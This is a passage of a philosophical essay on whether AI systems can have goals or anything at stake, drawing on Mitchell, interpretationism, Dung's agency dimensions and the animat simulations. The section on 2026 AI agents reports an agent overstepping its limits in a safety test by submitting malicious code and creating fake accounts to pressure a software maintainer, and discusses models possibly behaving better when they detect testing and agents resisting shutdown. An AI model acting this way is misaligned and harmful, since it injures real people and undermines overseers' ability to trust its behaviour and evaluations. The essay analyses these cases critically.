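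The remaining question is whether the need belongs to anything. The talk *Desire homuncularism*, which draws on work by Terrence Deacon, gives one reason to doubt that it does. It suggests that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones, and that systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, have no "skin in the game" because they lack these simpler desires. The delivery robot seems to have the same problem, because its designer has put a single number at the top and its wheels and chips aren't trying to do anything. But a bacterium's enzymes don't have desires either, so at some point desires have to come from something simpler that isn't a desire. Mitchell's candidate would be chemistry that keeps itself going.

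A rule that deletes a program when it fails can connect an existing stake to something new, but it is much less clear that the rule can create a stake. A simulated program might have to collect virtual food, with its weights and memory permanently deleted if it fails. The deletion is a real event, and it depends on what the program does. Yet someone could attach the same rule to a spreadsheet, deleting it whenever the total in the last column fell below zero, and few people would think the spreadsheet now had a stake in its total. A gunman who threatens to shoot a hostage if a share price falls does give the hostage a stake in the share price, but only because the hostage already had a life to lose.

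The best argument that a machine could have something at stake compares it with a bacterium. A bacterium isn't conscious of its goals, and when it dies, all that ends is a pattern that its own activity maintained. If that is enough to give it something at stake, then a program that maintained itself in the same way should have something at stake too. The spreadsheet doesn't maintain itself, and neither does the program that collects virtual food, since it only meets a condition for being left alone. A program whose memory steadily decayed, and which had to find resources and use them to repair that memory, would be a better candidate. Jaeger would still object that such a program doesn't maintain the computer it runs on. Mitchell allows for software entities in simulated worlds, but he does so when discussing how a system could learn about causes, so his remark doesn't settle whether such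 a program would have anything at stake.

Neither objection would apply to a physical machine that rebuilt its own worn parts, including the parts that do the rebuilding. Mitchell would find it hard to deny that this machine had a stake without giving up his explanation of why the bacterium has one. Shea, who thinks AI could come to have purposes of its own, would presumably agree that the machine had a stake. The battery robot is far from being such a machine, and Yang's characters are even further from it.

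Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may come to care for others whose survival is tied to their own. But in one study they cite, which simulated pairs of agents that each had to keep their own internal states in balance to survive, an agent that could merely observe its partner's condition did not help. Agents helped only when their own drive included their partner's needs. So a machine with a stake in its own survival wouldn't automatically care about anyone else's, and its designers would have to build that in as well. Mitchell ends the epilogue of *Free Agents* by asking whether people should build such an intelligence at all, and leaves the question open.

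## Whether goals need a stake at all

Many philosophers think a system can have goals without having anything at stake. If they are right, whether anyone could build a machine with something to lose doesn't matter to this dispute. According to interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has a goal if attributing one to it is the best way to explain and predict what it does. On this view, a functional goal is a real goal, wherever it came from and whether or not the system would be worse off for failing to achieve it.

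### Does ChatGPT want anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this view to LLMs. On an interpretationist account, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to work. Someone who walks to the fridge and opens it presumably wants food and believes there is some inside. If a chatbot's behaviour is rich and orderly enough to fit the same pattern, it has desires in the same sense.

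A chatbot only produces text, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this doesn't rule out beliefs and desires, since a person who could only write messages would still have both. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. One version of ChatGPT offered more if it had already played the responder. Agents that write software are better evidence, since they break a task into parts, test their code and try something else when it fails.

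Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open. The agents they discuss are told by users what to achieve, and they start each session with no memory of the last. A small change in the wording of a prompt can also change what an LLM does, which is odd for something with a settled aim. They suggest two possible answers to this last problem. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single constant goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the different answers. It should be possible to tell these apart by having a chatbot play chess against a user who would obviously rather win. The chatbot should beat the user if it wants to win at chess, and let the user win if it wants to please.

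Mitchell would probably reply that the agents' goals would not become their own merely because nobody else had specified them, though this is a reconstruction. An accountant's goal of finishing a tax return comes from a client, but the accountant has further reasons for taking it on, such as rent to pay, and would be worse off for failing. A software agent has no such reasons. If its developer let it pick a task at random, nobody else would have specified the task, but the agent would still have nothing at stake in it.

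An interpretationist could answer that the accountant just has more goals than the agent. Every chain of reasons ends in something wanted for no further reason. Mitchell thinks an organism's chain ends in staying alive, but it takes a separate argument to show that having goals requires a chain that ends there.

Representationalists require more than orderly behaviour, but they don't require a stake either. They hold that a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Researchers can look for such states inside a neural network. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A second program, given only the network's internal activity, could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is closer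 to a belief than a desire, because it represents the current state of the board, not a desired outcome. If researchers found a state that represented an outcome and steered the network towards it across many different prompts, representationalists would have good evidence of a goal, but Mitchell would still ask what was at stake for the network.

### Goals by degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives a more exact account of functional goals. A system has goals in a minimal sense if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. "Aims" and "tries" mean only that describing the system this way helps people predict, understand or control it. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because supposing that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. A bacterium and a chess program both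 qualify. Dung adds, following Dennett, that these goals are objective patterns in behaviour and don't exist only for an observer.

Goal-directedness is one of five dimensions in Dung's account. The others are autonomy (starting to act without outside help, and learning), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons that one can reflect on). Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and experimenters can test for the higher ones. They might train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. A rat that presses to get the food will stop, while one that presses out of habit will carry on for a while. The test doesn't depend on whether the rat needs the food to survive.

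Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose seven dimensions instead, including the ability to represent one's surroundings and to learn when events don't match expectations. They see little reason to deny a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent". The larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when there is dust. Both differ from a grain of sand drifting in a current, even if the sand happens to follow the same path.

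Mitchell doesn't object to degrees of agency, since he and Potter also expect agency profiles to vary. He would presumably object that these lists leave out whether anything is at stake for the system itself. A larva that never finds a reef dies, but when a vacuum cleaner misses the dust, the dirty floor is a problem for its owner and not for the vacuum cleaner. Potter and Mitchell's criterion of normativity covers this difference, and neither of the other lists has an equivalent.

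Dung argues that an account of agency should be neutral about origins, so that it can cover machines as well as animals. But a test of self-maintenance is also neutral about origins, since a bacterium that chemists had assembled from scratch would pass it. A better reason not to require a stake is that having one may make no difference to behaviour, since a perfect robotic copy of the larva, with nothing to lose, would swim to the same reef.

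### Two networks that behave alike

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, used a simulation to ask what such a difference inside a system might consist of. Blocks of two sizes fell through a small grid, and a simulated creature, or animat, moved left and right to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Its brain was a network of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. The wiring mutated at random, and animats that dealt correctly with more blocks had more descendants. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 separate populations had produced animats that never made a mistake.

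An observer could perfectly predict the results of any of these 13 by describing it as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. But they differed inside: in some, signals ran only from the sensors towards the motors, while six had feedback connections. In one of these six that Albantakis examined, two hidden elements affected each other.

Albantakis counted only this second kind of network as containing a causally autonomous entity. The measure comes from integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. It starts with how much the present state of each part constrains what came before and what comes next. For example, if a switch turns on only when both its inputs are on, and it is on now, only one of the four possible combinations of inputs can have come before. Φ (phi) is the amount of this information lost when the network is cut in two at the place where the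 cut loses the least. In a one-way network, some cut always loses nothing, because the earlier elements receive nothing from the later ones, so Φ is 0. When two elements constrain each other, every cut between them loses some information, so Φ is above 0. Albantakis concluded that these two elements form a single whole with a boundary of its own, while the one-way network is just "a cascade of switches" around which an observer could draw a boundary anywhere.

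If this is right, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a system contains a single entity that its goals could belong to. But an interpretationist can reply that the networks are two ways of having the same goal, much as a petrol car and an electric car can both take someone to work. The simulation can't show which view is right, because the networks differ in autonomy only if Φ measures autonomy.

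On Mitchell's account, both animats would lack a stake. Integration resembles one of his and Potter's eight criteria, but neither network did any work to stay in existence, and the experimenters chose the score that determined which animats reproduced. Albantakis describes even the integrated animat as a long way from an agent with intrinsic goals.

### What AI agents did in 2026

People who worry about AI risk often argue that a system able to carry out long tasks will also have functional goals. Nobody can fully plan a long project in advance, because something unexpected will go wrong. To finish, a system must notice the problem and find another way to the same end. If it does so whatever gets in its way, then, judged from outside, it wants that end. Systems that are better at long tasks should therefore show more of this wanting, although the end may not be the one their developers intended.

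Critics point out that a user can often make the same system pursue a different end by changing the prompt. A chess program can win against almost any defence, but it does nothing if someone tips over the board. So this kind of wanting can be narrow and easy to redirect. Mitchell could accept the whole argument, since it isn't about what the system stands to lose.

AI agents have become much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original tests, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially in new results that include much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities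 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. As tasks get longer, it becomes harder to predict what an agent will do without asking what it is trying to achieve.

An incident in July 2026 is a more troubling example of the same thing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI (2026) reported in October that, in the most severe case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

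Nobody had asked the agent to do any of this, and a random malfunction wouldn't explain a series of steps that all served one purpose. The steps make more sense if the agent was trying to solve the challenge and the maintainer was in the way, which is a good reason to attribute a functional goal to it.

It is harder to say which goal the model had. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test. In its written reasoning, the model often claimed on inadequate grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Someone who infers goals from actions would conclude that the model put finishing the task above avoiding harm.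 Goldstein and Levinstein allow for another explanation, in which training leaves an agent with competing tendencies. The answer and the attack might then come from different tendencies with no settled ranking.

Anthropic did its own analysis of the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. If they could tell, anyone inferring their goals from their good behaviour has only weak evidence of what they would pursue outside tests.

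Neither explanation would show that the goals were intrinsic. The agents acted as one would expect of a system pursuing its assigned task by bad means, and a goal can be borrowed even when nobody approves of how the system pursues it. Even an agent that fought to avoid deletion wouldn't settle the matter, since it may resist only because it can't finish its task once deleted. Mythos 5 doesn't maintain itself, so Mitchell would presumably say that it has no goals of its own, however determined its behaviour. An interpretationist could agree with him on every detail of the incident but would say that there was nothing further to find out about its goals.

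### The forecast about general intelligence

Mitchell told Yang that scaling up LLMs wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence "because they're not alive". This is different from claiming that they have no goals. Someone could agree with him about goals and still expect LLMs to match people at every intellectual task. To support his prediction, Mitchell must also assume that general intelligence requires life, or something that only life provides.

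Albantakis's results offer a little evidence about integration, a property of living systems. The one-way networks did the task perfectly, and Albantakis notes that a large enough one-way network could in principle do any task. But in a harder version, where animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they needed more memory and evolved more integrated networks. Integration may make intelligence easier to achieve without being necessary for it, and the same could be true of being alive.

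Mathematics is a more serious test. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success. Those systems weren't alive and lost nothing when a proof failed, so at least some kinds of original intellectual work don't require a stake. Mitchell could reply that mathematics is a special case, because it needs little contact with the physical world and a computer can often check the answer.

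Some of the evidence fits that reply. According to Newsroom America, METR also found that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks also exaggerate what AI can do in real research. By his comparison, the task lengths that people extrapolate from METR's results at an 80% success rate are 33 times those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times those Google finds.

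But weak judgement has a simpler explanation than the lack of a stake. Reinforcement learning works best when developers can score an answer quickly and automatically, and it is hard to score a choice of research direction when the results may take years to appear. If models catch up with people once developers find better ways to score such work, Mitchell's explanation will look wrong. It would look better if models stopped improving while machines that had to maintain themselves continued to improve.

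Mitchell could also point out that he was talking about scaling, while the systems of 2026 rely on reinforcement learning and tools as well as size. That might save his forecast, but not his main reason for it, because tools don't make a system alive. Tools do partly address his other complaints, that LLMs weren't anchored in the world and weren't doing anything. The models have improved a great deal without being alive, so contact with the world probably mattered more than being alive, at least for the abilities they have gained so far.

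### Harm and moral status

A common fear about advanced AI is that it will seek power because resources and influence help with almost any goal. Dung suggests that a system must have goals in the minimal sense to seek power systematically, and that it becomes more dangerous as its autonomy, efficacy and planning increase. None of these requires a stake. Dung rated plain LLMs low on autonomy and efficacy because they waited for a prompt and then produced only text, but the agents in AISI's test acted on the live internet. Having a stake might give a machine an extra motive to resist its operators, but lacking one would not have made Mythos 5 less dangerous to the maintainer it targeted.

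Mitchell didn't discuss such dangers with Yang. Yang thought that very powerful machines should share some fundamental human qualities, because people would otherwise find them hard to work with.

Whether a system has a stake matters more directly to its moral status, meaning whether it matters morally for its own sake. If nothing can be good or bad for an LLM, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong it by deleting it. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that to harm something is to frustrate its desires. If functional desires count as desires on this view, it might be possible to harm a chatbot even if nothing is at stake for it in Mitchell's sense.

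Dung denies that minimal goals are enough for moral status, because a system can have them without its interests mattering to it in a morally relevant way. He mentions the possibility that a being's interests count when it can reflect on them and endorse them. This differs from having a stake in Mitchell's sense, since a bacterium has a stake but can't reflect on anything, and a future AI might reflect on its goals and endorse them with nothing to lose. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, rather than on a stake or reflection. On that view, washing one's hands doesn't wrong the bacteria, even though it defeats their goals. An AI's lack of a stake would then rule out moral status only if a system needed a stake to feel anything.

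In the interview, Mitchell raised the question of AI welfare without answering it, asking Yang whether he was "building moral patients", meaning beings that deserve concern for their own sake. Yang expected this to become a very important problem eventually, but not yet, partly because players hadn't bonded with the characters strongly enough to be upset at losing them. He compared such a loss to having a large Instagram account deleted. Mitchell then asked whether the agents would be unhappy, and Yang replied that developers could make them accept deletion. That wouldn't settle whether deletion was bad for them, since someone given a drug that made them content to die would still lose just as much by dying.
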